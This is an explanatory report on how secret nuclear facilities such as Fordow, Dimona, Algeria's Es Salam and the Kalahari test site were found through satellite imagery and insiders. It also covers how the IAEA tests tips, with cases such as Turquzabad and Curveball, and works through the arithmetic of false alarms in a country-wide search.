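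The agent's report had let governments identify the plant in secret, but inspectors gained access because of the letter and the announcement. Norman Roule, who managed intelligence on Iran for the CIA, later said the discovery helped convince Russia and China that Iran had not been open about its program.

### What the inspectors saw in the second hall

Iran had declared that the plant would enrich uranium to less than 5 percent, the level used in power reactors. When inspectors arrived in late October 2009, the piping in one hall matched that declaration. In the other hall, workers were tearing out the piping and cutting away rock to enlarge the area where uranium enters the cascades. Iran said it had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed bigger ovens for heating the uranium. Two weeks later, all the piping in that hall was gone.

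In *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir*, Albright, Pabian and Stricker explain why this alarmed some inspectors. Highly enriched uranium can start an accidental chain reaction if too much of it sits in one container, so a plant that handles it uses small feed tanks. Natural uranium needs large ones, which would not have fitted in the original space. These inspectors came to think that Iran had designed the second hall to take uranium from 20 percent to weapon grade and was now converting it in a hurry. Albright and colleagues find this conclusion the most convincing but acknowledge that some evidence contradicts it and that not everyone accepts it. The inspectors' suspicions did not become public at the time.

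### The project behind the plant

In early 2018 Israel seized part of Iran's nuclear archive. The seized material included a photograph of buildings under construction for a project code-named Al Ghadir. Albright and colleagues compared the photograph with satellite images, identified the buildings as Fordow's support complex, and dated the picture to 2004 or earlier. Albright and Pabian (2018), in *Qom Site Layout*, had already laid a drawing from the archive over an image of Fordow and found that the tunnel entrances lined up.

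According to the papers, Al Ghadir was part of the Amad Plan, Iran's program of the early 2000s to make five nuclear weapons for missiles. Construction began as early as 2002. The plant was to take uranium already enriched to about 3 percent and raise it above 90 percent, producing enough for one or two weapons a year. About one atom in 140 is uranium-235 in natural uranium, compared with one in 33 at 3 percent, so the earlier enrichment has already removed roughly three quarters of the unwanted atoms. Albright and colleagues estimate that starting at 3 percent instead of with natural uranium would about triple the plant's yearly output of weapon-grade uranium. This partly answers the FAS objection that Fordow was too small to be of much use for weapons.

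The archive also changes how to interpret the commercial images. The IAEA had found from satellite pictures that Iran built the first tunnel entrances between 2002 and 2004. Iran said the tunnels were "contingency centers" in case of attack and that it later assigned one of them to enrichment. Brannan's theory that Iran had converted a military tunnel was broadly similar. If the archive is accurate, Iran intended the tunnels for enrichment from the beginning. It reorganized and reduced the Amad Plan in 2003 and later transferred the site to its civilian atomic energy organization. The little activity visible in pictures from 2005 and early 2006 would then reflect a pause, and the argument over whether work began in 2006, 2007 or 2008 would be about when it resumed. Iran still denies that it ever designed the plant to make weapon-grade uranium.

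As far as Albright and colleagues can determine, neither Western intelligence nor the IAEA knew about Al Ghadir before 2018. This is somewhat at odds with the account of Akbari's spying. The archive includes a draft order for the Defense Ministry, then under Ali Shamkhani, to take over enrichment from 3 percent to weapon grade. Akbari had served as Shamkhani's deputy, which makes it more plausible that he knew about Fordow. But if he was spying for Britain from 2004 and knew about the plant from its early days, the report should have arrived well before 2008. Perhaps he learned of it late, or told his handlers only part of what he knew. Britain may also have known more than it shared.

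### What defectors are now said to have known

The CIA was recruiting Iranian insiders throughout these years. The Los Angeles Times (2007) disclosed a program called Brain Drain, which encouraged scientists and military officers to defect. The program was part of a larger intelligence effort that supplied much of the basis for the November 2007 estimate, although officials would not say how much had come from defectors. Nothing in the estimate indicates that any defector had mentioned a plant near Qom.

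Much more detail came out in April 2026, when The New Yorker published David Kirkpatrick's *He Helped Stop Iran from Getting the Bomb*, which Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 4/7/26* (2026) excerpted. Its main source is Kevin Chalker, a former CIA officer who approached Iranian nuclear scientists for the agency. In extracts in Slashdot's *America's CIA Recruited Iran's Nuclear Scientists*, Chalker says he usually had about ten minutes to offer a scientist a new life in America and warn him that he would be assassinated if he refused. Three quarters of those he approached eventually cooperated. A more senior CIA official broadly confirmed his account of how the program began. Kirkpatrick found no evidence that the United States had killed any scientists itself.

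Some of the recruits knew the sites well. According to the news site Hvylya, which summarizes the article, one scientist with access to Natanz agreed to cooperate, and the CIA asked Chalker to send him back into Iran instead of bringing him out. The Pentagon used defectors' knowledge to build life-size underground replicas of Iranian facilities, accurate down to the thickness of the walls, and the Air Force used the replicas to plan its raids on Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. In June 2025 American bombers dropped 12 bunker-busting bombs on Fordow.

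Chalker has reasons to present his work favorably, and the article suggests he may resent the CIA for not helping him in a later lawsuit. Gary Samore, a former Obama administration official who worked on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, partly supports his account. Samore said American intelligence on Iran's facilities was as detailed as blueprints, but he could not trace any particular detail to a defector. Chalker says information he helped obtain laid the groundwork for a cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges around 2010, the nuclear deal and the 2025 strikes, but he does not include the discovery of Fordow.

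## When have images found a site before any known insider report?

In early 1991, American analysts doing routine satellite surveillance came across a nuclear reactor that Algeria was building in the desert, apparently without a tip from anyone. This is the clearest known case of an image coming before any known insider report. American spy planes may also have photographed Israel's reactor at Dimona two years before anyone is known to have told Washington about the site, and Soviet satellites may have found a South African nuclear test site without a tip, but both accounts depend on disputed recollections. No outsider is known to have identified a centrifuge plant from overhead images alone.

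### Algeria's reactor in the desert

The reactor, Es Salam, which Algeria had bought from China, is near Birine, about 250 kilometers south of Algiers according to FAS's *Algeria Special Weapons*. Foreign governments knew that Algeria had a small civil nuclear program and that it had recently started up a one-megawatt research reactor, but nobody seems to have been searching the desert for a larger one. Many Chinese and Algerian officials and builders must have known about Es Salam, but as far as the public record shows, none of them told the Americans.

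Analysts could tell that the site was a reactor, but not what Algeria wanted it for. That spring, leaks to the Washington Times set off an argument inside the administration of George H. W. Bush over whether Algeria had started a weapons program (Burr, 2007). Technicians estimated from the size of the cooling towers that the reactor had a capacity of about 40 megawatts, more than a simple research reactor needs. The site had no electrical facilities or large towns nearby, so it was unlikely to be a power station.

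FAS gives the reactor's rating as 15 megawatts, so the estimate was more than two and a half times too high. A cooling tower can be larger than its reactor needs, so its size is a better guide to the reactor's maximum possible heat output than to its actual output.

The Algerian case still counts against both versions of the claim that images mostly confirm what insiders reveal. No known insider told analysts where to look, and they recognized the reactor without an insider's help.

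### Dimona: photographs in 1958, a conclusion in 1960

Israel began digging at Dimona, in the Negev Desert near Beersheba, in early 1958 to build a plutonium-producing reactor with French help. Dino Brugioni, who worked at the CIA's photographic center, later recalled that a U-2, a high-altitude American spy plane, photographed the excavations in the first half of that year. He said the center judged the site a "probable" nuclear one. The center's director showed the pictures to President Dwight Eisenhower and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. According to Brugioni, neither man reacted.

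If he remembered correctly, analysts had located and partly identified the site about two years before the first known human report that explicitly mentions it. However, Cohen and Burr caution in *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (2015) that such recollections need support from government records. They call it a puzzle whether the U-2 photographs were especially revealing, or even circulated among the intelligence agencies. The government's own review of the failure, from January 1961, doesn't mention the U-2, but the review had a fairly low classification, so it may have left out the most sensitive material.

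Human sources had also given at least two early hints, neither of which named Dimona. In April 1958 the chairman of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission told an American diplomat that Israel planned an "experimental" reactor. American analysts assumed he meant a small research reactor that the United States was helping Israel build at Soreq. In June 1959 Norway told an American official that it was selling Israel heavy water, but a memo about the sale never reached senior officials.

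A third report, in mid-1959, did concern the site in the Negev. It came from what the review called "special intelligence sources", which in American usage usually means intercepted messages. The National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed* explains that analysts discounted it because other information in the same item was demonstrably untrue.

The first known human report about the site reached the American embassy in late July 1960. An employee of the American company that had installed the Soreq reactor said the French were helping to build a 60-megawatt power reactor near Beersheba. He had heard this from the director of an Israeli oil company. The description was partly wrong, since the reactor was not meant to generate electricity. More than a hundred American documents from 1960 and 1961 were still classified when Cohen and Burr wrote, so there may have been an earlier report.

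American officials then began to look more closely. In September, the ambassador's party asked about the construction during a helicopter tour, and their Israeli host said it was a textile plant. By the end of the year, British and American military attachés had taken photographs from the ground that plainly showed the reactor dome. In November, Henry Gomberg, a University of Michigan nuclear engineer visiting as a consultant, concluded from conversations with Israeli scientists that they were building a large secret reactor like one at Marcoule in France. The National Security Archive treats his testimony as the final proof. On December 8, 1960, a formal intelligence estimate concluded that Israel was building a reactor complex and that making plutonium for weapons was at least one of its major purposes.

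About two and a half years passed between the photographs Brugioni described and the official conclusion. The 1961 review found that the agencies could have understood Israel's intentions at least a year earlier if they had properly interpreted the information they already had. Cohen and Burr argue that early American pressure on France and Norway might have ended the project.

Dimona is decent evidence that images can locate a site before human sources do, though much of it depends on one man's memory. The case offers little evidence that images can replace human sources in identifying what a site is, because as far as the documents show, analysts reached a firm conclusion only after several people had talked.

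### Who put Moscow on to the Kalahari test site?

In 1977 South Africa was preparing a place to test nuclear weapons underground, at Vastrap in the Kalahari Desert. The site consisted mainly of two deep shafts, a support camp and an airfield. In the standard version, which Lewis tells in Arms Control Wonk's *Geolocating the Kalahari Test Site* (2015), a Soviet satellite photographed the site on July 3 and 4, and a second satellite then photographed it again. On August 6 the Soviet embassy in Washington delivered a letter in which Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, warned President Jimmy Carter that South Africa was preparing a test.

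The alternative version involves Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer who spied for Soviet military intelligence for about two decades. *Treasons of conscience* (Bergman, 2000), an article based on an interview with Gerhardt, reports that he arranged a visit to the test site, photographed it and sent the pictures to Moscow. If this happened before July 1977, the satellite images may have been taken to follow up on his report.

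Bergman doesn't date the visit, and he attributes the Soviet alarm to both Gerhardt's information and the satellites. According to the Wilson Center's *Spies in South Africa*, the satellites came first, and Gerhardt, a naval officer, confirmed what they had found. Nongqai, a magazine about the history of South Africa's security forces, claims instead that the Soviets moved a satellite over the site as a direct result of Gerhardt's report. Its account of the episode offers no evidence for this and places his visit in a passage about 1978, so its chronology is hard to trust.

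One detail in Bergman's article slightly favors satellites over Gerhardt as the Soviets' source. When South African investigators looked for the leak, they put Gerhardt on their first list of suspects but soon removed him, because the Soviets had material he had no access to. Gerhardt says he got it by breaking into other officers' safes, but it might also have come from satellite images or another spy. According to the Wilson Center, a Polish intelligence officer worked for nearly 15 years at Armscor, the state arms company that built South Africa's bombs.

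Gerhardt had been spying since the early 1960s, and his handlers were particularly curious about nuclear weapons, so he had probably told Moscow that South Africa had a nuclear program well before satellites photographed Vastrap. That would have given Moscow reason for suspicion, but it is unresolved whether he also supplied the site's location. Vastrap therefore can't count as a firm case of images coming first.

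The American side is better documented. *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa* (Christopher, 1977) includes a draft reply to Brezhnev requesting the site's coordinates, size, layout and exact nature. History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR* reports that the Americans appear to have had similar satellite images already. They could have had the images and still requested these details if nobody had examined the images closely, or if analysts had seen the site and failed to recognize it.

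On August 13, American officials still didn't expect to reach a definitive conclusion soon, according to a memo published by the National Security Archive. The next day, the State Department told the French government that technical intelligence had confirmed a facility with many of the essential characteristics of an underground test site. That was eight days after Brezhnev's letter, compared with more than two years at Dimona. The American cue came from a rival government whose own source might have been a satellite, a spy or both.

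South Africa hadn't tried to hide the site from above, but American analysts still underestimated the depth of its shafts. Lewis describes a hurried report from September 1977 in which analysts put one shaft at 150 meters, based on the frame above it, and the other at 77.5 meters, based on the number of steel casing segments lying nearby. The actual depths were 385 and 216 meters. The casing was needed only for the top 75 meters or so, which were sand, and the drillers had continued into the granite below. For a second report in 1978, analysts used a published geological study and the number of granite cutters used at the site to estimate the second shaft's depth at between 169 and 227 meters, a range that includes the true depth.

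### Reactors at places analysts already knew

A search is much easier when the new reactor is next to an old one, as it was at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear center. Declassified satellite images analyzed by CSIS show that construction of the center began between June 1963 and July 1964. The center received a small Soviet-designed research reactor. According to a former CIA analyst, American analysts first realized in 1984 that another reactor under construction there could produce significant amounts of plutonium.

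No insider is publicly known to have reported the North Korean reactor. Images most likely led to its discovery, since the country was largely closed to foreigners and the reactor had a cooling tower. *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons*, from the Congressional Research Service, notes that the tower was later destroyed under an international agreement. Recognizing the reactor did not immediately reveal its purpose. According to the National Security Archive, the CIA identified the North Korean program in the early 1980s but did not at first conclude that the country wanted weapons.

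Pakistan's Khushab complex is a similar case. It already had one well-known plutonium-producing reactor when Pakistan began adding others. In 2006 the Institute for Science and International Security used commercial satellite images to reveal a second reactor under construction, and it later revealed a third and a fourth the same way. American officials said they already knew about the second reactor, but how they knew is secret. The Institute also thought at first that this reactor might be many times more powerful than American officials believed, a bigger error than the one in Algeria.

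In both cases, analysts could return to a known complex and look for changes rather than search a whole country. The cases are therefore better evidence that images can reveal a reactor's purpose than that images can help analysts find an unknown site.

### Centrifuges in a familiar building

South Africa's enrichment plant is a useful comparison with its test site because the same agencies were watching both. South Africa announced in 1970 that it had invented a new enrichment process, and the pilot plant's location at Valindaba was publicly known. But the documents in Richelson (2006), *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb*, show that the CIA still could not say exactly how the process worked in March 1975, though its analysts had narrowed several possible methods to one resembling a German technique that forces gas through curved nozzles. By early May South Africa had released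 some details itself. In November 1976 analysts judged that the plant could enrich uranium above 20 percent. They used published photographs of the equipment, which South Africa had allowed people to see.

Analysts suspected North Korea of enriching uranium and were already watching Yongbyon, but they still seem to have missed the centrifuges there. In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment program. According to a June 2002 CIA report, described by the journalist Seymour Hersh and cited in Nautilus Institute's *NDRC Nuclear Notebook*, Pakistan had supplied centrifuges in 1997. In November 2010, North Korean officials took Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, and his Stanford colleagues into a modern centrifuge hall at Yongbyon.

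The centrifuge hall was in a building once used to make reactor fuel, so construction there was easy to explain. American intelligence may have known more than it said, but no outsider had publicly identified the plant before North Korea showed it to visitors. The North Koreans said they had begun work in April 2009. Many specialists doubted that anyone could install about 2,000 centrifuges so quickly without practice, and suspected that North Korea had another plant elsewhere.

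One candidate is a large hall at Kangson, near Pyongyang, which researchers named publicly in 2018. American intelligence had reportedly suspected it for years. Overhead images couldn't establish what the building was for, and some experts thought it was more likely a workshop for centrifuge parts or other machinery. In September 2024 North Korea published photographs of its leader, Kim Jong Un, walking among centrifuges at an unnamed site. The IAEA later said the photographs were consistent with the structure of the main building at Kangson. As at Al Kibar, much of the identification relied on pictures taken inside, although this time the government had released them itself.

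Images became more useful once analysts knew what to watch. In January 2016 the Institute examined a single satellite image of Yongbyon. Its summary, reproduced in North Korean Economy Watch's *Yongbyon Development Page*, says the image confirmed that the reactor was operating, although only periodically and at reduced power. The Institute was less certain about two other buildings in the same image, calling the centrifuge plant "likely" to be operational and the other building a "possible" isotope separation facility.

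### Pickaxe Mountain and Isfahan

The most recent Iranian cases fit the same pattern, although Iran disclosed both projects itself. In 2020 an explosion wrecked a centrifuge assembly workshop at Natanz, and Iran said it would build a replacement inside the nearby mountains. Commercial images have since shown tunnel entrances and growing heaps of excavated rock at a peak that Western analysts call Pickaxe Mountain. Images taken after the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025 showed construction continuing.

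The images don't show what the tunnels are for. Iran's stated purpose, assembling centrifuges, is plausible. The halls might also be meant for running centrifuges or storing enriched uranium, and all these uses could look much the same from outside. As at Fordow, the heaps of rock show only how much space Iran has dug out.

On June 12, 2025, Iran announced that it had another enrichment site in a secure place, without saying where. Grossi later said the site was at Isfahan, a large nuclear complex that satellites had photographed for decades, but the exact building was uncertain. Israel attacked Iran the day after the announcement, before inspectors could visit. No outsider is publicly known to have identified the site from images before Iran announced it.

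### Is cooling the dividing line?

These cases suggest that images can reveal reactors but not enrichment plants, because only reactors need visible cooling. This holds fairly well for identification. Analysts recognized the reactors in Algeria and at Yongbyon without a known insider, but they needed people, ground photographs or an official visit to be confident about centrifuges.

Cooling equipment helps analysts only if they can see it, and at Al Kibar they couldn't until Syria laid pipes to the river. At Dimona, the agencies could have investigated the excavations in 1958, long before there was anything to cool, but information did not reach the right people.

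Some enrichment sites are exceptions too. Images of the unfinished halls at Natanz helped lead American analysts to suspect enrichment there, and analysts linked Ash Sharqat to Iraq's nuclear program because it resembled Tarmiya. A gaseous diffusion plant would be far easier to recognize than a centrifuge hall.

Images generally reveal a site's purpose when it has a visible feature that is hard to explain any other way. Reactors often have such a feature, and so did the Kalahari site, with its deep shafts in an empty desert. Centrifuge plants rarely have one after the roof is on. Finding a site depends less on the type of plant, because a large excavation can attract attention whatever it is for.

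### The arithmetic of searching everywhere

A search of a whole country also has to deal with false alarms, and here a cue can matter more than a sharper picture. Suppose that a country has 100,000 large buildings and 5 of them are secret enrichment plants. An invented detection method flags 95 percent of the real plants and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the other buildings. The expected results are:

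- real plants flagged: 0.95 × 5 = 4.75
- ordinary buildings flagged: 0.01 × 99,995 ≈ 1,000

A flagged building therefore has a roughly 0.5 percent chance (4.75 out of about 1,005) of being a real plant. Analysts would have to investigate about 1,000 ordinary warehouses and factories to find fewer than 5 plants, and they could not send inspectors to all of them.

Now suppose a truck driver says he delivered centrifuge parts to an industrial district with 200 large buildings, one of which is a real plant. On average, the same method should flag 0.95 real plants and 1.99 ordinary buildings. The chance that a flagged building is the plant is now 0.95 divided by 2.94, or about 32 percent. Analysts could watch all of the roughly three flagged buildings every day.

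The detection method has not improved. To get the same 32 percent without the driver, the method would have to wrongly flag only about one ordinary building in 10,000 instead of one in 100. The 32 percent also depends on the driver being right. If there were only an even chance that the district contained a plant, it would fall to about 19 percent.

A second kind of evidence can help nearly as much as the driver. Suppose analysts had another test, such as a check of purchasing records, with the same error rates as the first but unrelated mistakes. A building flagged by both tests would have about a 31 percent chance of being a real plant. Another picture from the same angle would help much less, because a warehouse that looks like a centrifuge hall in one picture will probably look like one in the next.

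The remote desert setting helps explain how images revealed Algeria's reactor. Such a desert has very few large buildings, so an unexpected one stands out and analysts have few false alarms to rule out. The same reactor on the edge of an industrial city might have gone unnoticed for longer, although its cooling towers would still have been a clue.

### What automated search can do

Software can examine far more images than people can. In a 2017 test, researchers at the University of Missouri trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to find surface-to-air missile sites in about 90,000 square kilometers of southeastern China. Analysts who reviewed the network's suggestions took about 42 minutes, while searching by eye took roughly 60 hours. Both methods found about 90 percent of the sites.

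This is a large saving, and newer software can probably do better. But missile sites suit this kind of search. They often have a distinctive layout visible from above, and China has enough of them to provide training examples. Few centrifuge plants are known. Several are underground, and the others can look like ordinary factories. A program trained on them might learn features that the next secret plant doesn't have. A 90 percent success rate is also little evidence that a program would be useful in a search for five buildings among 100,000, unless the researchers report how many false alarms it would produce in that search.

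Automated search seems more promising for noticing change, such as new digging at a remote site or a new cooling line at a known complex. It could have alerted analysts sooner to the excavations at Dimona or the construction in Algeria. At Yongbyon in 2009, a program might have flagged the work on the old fuel building, but an analyst would still have had to guess what North Korea was installing inside.

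## How are insiders' reports tested, and how often are they wrong?

Nobody has published a reliable error rate for insiders' reports about hidden nuclear sites. But enough have turned out to be false that the IAEA treats an outside report as a reason to ask questions, never as a finding. Analysts have also misread overhead images. In most of the cases that were resolved, someone eventually inspected the site.

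### From a tip to a finding

After Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme came to light in 1991, the IAEA's board confirmed that the agency could use intelligence from governments and could demand special inspections at places a state had not declared. The agency demanded one in North Korea in 1993, because plutonium samples didn't match the history that North Korea had declared and American satellite images showed what looked like two concealed waste stores at Yongbyon. North Korea refused access, which the agency had no means of enforcing, and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

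In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to a state's inspection agreement. In addition to its nuclear material, a state that adopts the protocol must declare uranium mines, enrichment research that uses no uranium, every building on a nuclear site, and workshops that make centrifuges or calutrons. Inspectors can ask to visit such places on 24 hours' notice, and they can take samples at any location they specify. A government hiding a plant will still leave it off the declaration, but a longer declaration contains more statements that an insider's tip could contradict. If Iraq had been under a protocol, failing to declare its magnet factories would have been a violation in itself, and inspectors could have asked about any factory a defector mentioned.

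A tip normally goes through several checks in Vienna before anyone travels. Analysts compare it with the state's declarations, earlier inspection reports and trade records, and look at commercial images of the site, often going back years. If the claim still seems plausible, the agency asks the state to explain, then asks for access. Inspectors who get in wipe surfaces with cotton cloth and send the samples to laboratories. If the results don't fit the state's explanation, the agency's head reports to the board, which can find the state in breach and refer it to the UN Security Council. The main weakness of this process is that asking for an explanation warns the state, which also decides when inspectors get in. *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Zappei and Colborne, 2026) reports that Syria let inspectors into Al Kibar only once before Assad fell, whereas the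 new authorities pointed them to a second site themselves.

Swipe samples are the hardest evidence for a government to dispute. A uranium oxide particle a thousandth of a millimeter across weighs about 6 trillionths of a gram and contains more than 10 billion uranium atoms. In natural uranium, about 90 million of those would be uranium-235, enough for a laboratory to measure the particle's enrichment. However, FDD (2019) points out that a sample reveals only what was on the spot an inspector wiped.

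Inspectors also have to work out where particles came from. In 2003 they found highly enriched uranium on surfaces at Natanz and at the workshop of Kala-Electric, the front company the exile group had named. Iran said the particles had arrived on secondhand centrifuge parts from abroad. In 2005 the agency compared the particles with parts that Pakistan supplied, and the results largely supported Iran's explanation.

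Some weapons work leaves no radioactive traces to sample. According to an analysis, reprinted in Mosaic, of the nuclear archive that Israel seized in 2018, Iranian officials sorted their projects in 2003 partly by whether the work would leave such traces. Work that would leave them stayed covert, while work with a plausible civilian purpose could move to universities. A clean sample is therefore decent evidence against a report of an enrichment plant, but almost no evidence against a report of, for example, computer modeling of a warhead.

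### Turquzabad

On September 27, 2018, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly that Iran was keeping a "secret atomic warehouse" in the Turquzabad district of Tehran. According to Iran International's *IAEA found traces of uranium at Iran’s Turquzabad warehouse*, he wanted the IAEA to go there immediately and claimed that Iran had already removed 15 kilograms of radioactive material. Iran said the site was a carpet-cleaning factory.

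The archive may have led Israel to the warehouse, but Israel could also have noticed the trucks emptying the yard, or learned of the place from a human source, though nobody has said so. Albright, Heinonen and colleagues (2018), in *Revealed*, write that Iran began to empty the yard after Israel had announced the capture of the archive. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, which published the study, Israel told the IAEA about the warehouse once it had "realized the significance of the site".

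Commercial images show shipping containers leaving the site through the summer of 2018. By September 20, a week before the speech, almost all of them had gone. The images couldn't show what was inside. A standard 20-foot container carries up to 25 tonnes, so 15 kilograms of material would be a tiny fraction of its capacity. But the timing cast doubt on the carpet story. The Institute for Science and International Security also saw activity from November until the inspectors' visit and interpreted it as a probable second clean-up.

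Inspectors visited in February 2019 by most accounts, though Davenport says April, and found particles of processed natural uranium. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2019), a spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organization replied that "particles can fly anywhere" and that a private company owned the warehouse, where anything could have happened. Dawn's *IAEA deeply concerned over Iran’s undeclared N-site* quotes the IAEA's complaint that after 18 months Iran still had no "technically credible explanation".

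Critics thought the agency had waited far too long. It had the Israeli briefing well before February, and Yukiya Amano, then its director general, answered Netanyahu's speech by saying that the agency took no outside information at face value. That rule was defensible after Iraq. Inspectors still found traces of uranium, which Davenport thinks would have been extremely difficult for Iran to remove completely. But the delay probably kept them from examining the containers. Inspectors who had arrived in June might have seen what was inside, and nobody outside Iran can say where the contents are now.

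Netanyahu's main claim, that Iran had kept nuclear material or contaminated equipment in the yard, was right. No one has confirmed the figure of 15 kilograms. Davenport also saw no indication that Iran was using the warehouse for current illicit work, contrary to the impression the speech gave.

Turquzabad became part of a larger case. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities* reports that inspectors sampled three undeclared locations in 2019 and 2020 and found signs of processed uranium at all three. Iran had delayed access to two of them for more than half a year. The agency later judged that Iran had stored nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018, according to *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025). In June 2025, more than six years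 after the first samples, the agency's board passed a resolution finding Iran in breach by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*. Iran called the resolution politically motivated.

### Iraqi defectors and a plant in the mountains

The engineer who fled Iraq in 1991 correctly reported the calutrons, though it is unclear what he said about 40 kilograms of uranium. Ten years later, other Iraqi sources were wrong about almost everything important.

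Adnan al-Haideri, a civil engineer, told The New York Times in December 2001 that he had renovated secret facilities for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, some of them in underground wells and one beneath a Baghdad hospital. The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam Hussein, had arranged the interview. Al-Haideri had reportedly just failed a CIA lie-detector test. In early 2004, American officials took him back to occupied Iraq to point out the sites and found no evidence that anyone had used them for weapons.

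Khidhir Hamza is a harder case because he had really worked in Iraq's nuclear program, in the 1970s and 1980s. That experience made him sound authoritative even about the years after he left the country in 1994. In July 2002 he told a Senate committee that Iraq could have enough weapon-grade uranium for three bombs by 2005. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that the nuclear program had ended in 1991 and found no concerted effort to restart it.

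A well-documented example of a false report surviving testing concerns biological weapons rather than nuclear sites. Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, a chemical engineer code-named "Curveball", sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and said that trucks were being used to make biological weapons. He said the trucks used a particular warehouse, but satellite images showed a wall across the route they would have taken. Analysts suggested that the wall was temporary or a deception. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented the claim about the trucks to the UN Security Council on February 5, 2003. Within days, UN inspectors visited the warehouse and found that the wall was permanent. Al-Janabi admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up.

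The images had contradicted him, but this didn't prevent the failure, which a Senate committee later attributed partly to how officials used the reports. According to NTI, the committee's chairman said in 2008 that the Bush administration had presented intelligence as fact when it was "unsubstantiated, contradicted or even nonexistent".

Documents can be false too. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. CALLS U.S. DATA ON IRAN’S NUCLEAR AIMS UNRELIABLE* reports that in March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that papers describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. The agency needed little more than an internet search to establish this. One letter carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office more than ten years before the letter's date.

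In an older Iraqi case, satellite images seemed to support the insiders' claim. In January 1991 the Kurdistan Democratic Party, which opposed Saddam Hussein, claimed that a facility in the Qarachoq mountains, southeast of Mosul, was nuclear. CNS's *Iraqi Nuclear Abstracts*, a collection of press summaries, reports that commercial photographs from a Soviet satellite showed a facility next to hydroelectric plants. The party linked it to a uranium mine 120 miles to the north, and its spokesman was "absolutely sure" that it was a nuclear plant. A British image analyst drew diagrams of the facility, and an American specialist who studied them thought it might be a centrifuge or gaseous diffusion plant.

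Inspectors never reported an enrichment plant there. In June 1991 American officials told a trade journal that a suspected calutron plant near a hydroelectric station in northern Iraq was not nuclear. This may have been the same place, though the summary doesn't name it. The satellite photograph had established only that a building existed. The specialist's opinion added less than it seemed to, because he was judging someone else's drawings of a site that the Kurds had already called nuclear. Northern Iraq did have a secret enrichment plant, but it was at Ash Sharqat, not at the site the Kurds had identified.

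### The exile group after Natanz

The National Council of Resistance of Iran has named many more sites since 2002, and at least one of its early claims held up well. In 2003 it drew attention to a research center at Lavizan-Shian, in Tehran. Iran International's *Exiled opposition group says Iran hid nuclear weapons hub in desert* notes that the same site appears in the IAEA's May 2025 report.

The group's later record is much weaker. In September 2010 it said there was a buried enrichment plant near Qazvin. American officials replied that they had known about the site for years and that it had nothing to do with the nuclear program, according to *US* (2010), an article on the partisan site Antiwar.com. That reply isn't conclusive, since their agencies had known about the tunnels at Fordow for years and mislabeled them. But nothing has come out since to support the group's claim. In 2013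 the group named another underground site without specifying what nuclear work would be done there. The Algemeiner's *Exiled Dissident Group Claims New Nuclear Site Being Built in Iran* reported at the time that analysts gave the group "a mixed track record".

The clearest failure of the National Council of Resistance of Iran was its claim in February 2015 that Iran was enriching uranium with advanced centrifuges deep under a Tehran compound it called Lavizan-3. Iran said a company made passports and identity cards there, and Jeffrey Lewis and a colleague confirmed this through someone who had recently been inside. Baxter (2015), in *Background on False Lavizan-3 Story*, checked the claim against satellite images.

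Some of Baxter's objections are stronger than others. He saw no electrical substation and no patches of melted snow where an underground hall would vent warm air, but a small centrifuge plant uses so little power that neither absence proves much. He also found no motor vehicle on the grounds in more than a dozen images over ten years, but so few images could easily miss a weekly delivery. His better argument is that anyone digging a large hall has to put the earth somewhere, and the surface where the hall was supposed to be had not changed since 2004. The group had also published a photograph of a door supposedly lined with lead against radiation, which was strange proof to offer because a couple of sheets of paper will stop the alpha particles that uranium gives off.

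The group made at least two large claims in the spring of 2025. In May it described a complex of nearly 2,500 acres in Semnan province, which it called the "Rainbow Site", where Iran was supposedly extracting tritium, a form of hydrogen that can make a nuclear weapon more powerful, allegedly under the cover of a chemical company. *Iranian uranium enrichment continues together with US talks* (Lappin, 2025) reports that Andrea Stricker of FDD, a think tank, urged caution about the group's claims and said that experts such as David Albright saw no sign of a tritium facility there. Her skepticism counts for more than most because FDD takes a hard line on Iran, which gave her every reason to welcome the report. In June the group announced the "Kavir Plan", a supposed successor to the Amad Plan with the same goal of five warheads for Shahab-3 missiles. No inspector has publicly confirmed either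 claim.

In February 2026 Jafarzadeh, the spokesman who had named Natanz, said that Iran was rebuilding its enrichment program at Isfahan. Fox News' *Iran rebuilding nuclear program despite Trump talks, opposition figure claims* shows that he relied at least partly on commercial satellite images that anyone could see. There was construction at Isfahan, and Iran had buried the tunnel entrances, but the images didn't establish that the work involved centrifuges. He also put Iran's nuclear spending at $2 trillion or more, a figure that is hard to take literally because, by his own account, it exceeds all the country's oil revenue since 1979.

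### When the images misled

In August 1998 American newspapers reported that intelligence agencies had spotted a huge excavation under a mountain at Kumchang-ri, about 40 kilometers from Yongbyon, with thousands of people at work. Officials feared that North Korea was building a reactor or a reprocessing plant there, in breach of a 1994 agreement. North Korea reportedly asked for $300 million to allow a visit. After months of talks, North Korea let an American team in, around the time that Washington promised a large amount of food aid.

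The team visited in May 1999 and found unfinished, empty tunnels. North Korea could have removed equipment in the nine months since the story broke, but that would not have altered the tunnels' size or shape, which the State Department concluded were wrong for a reactor. It also found the tunnels poorly designed for reprocessing. A second team found no change a year later. The analysts had correctly detected the digging but misjudged its purpose, which is still unclear.

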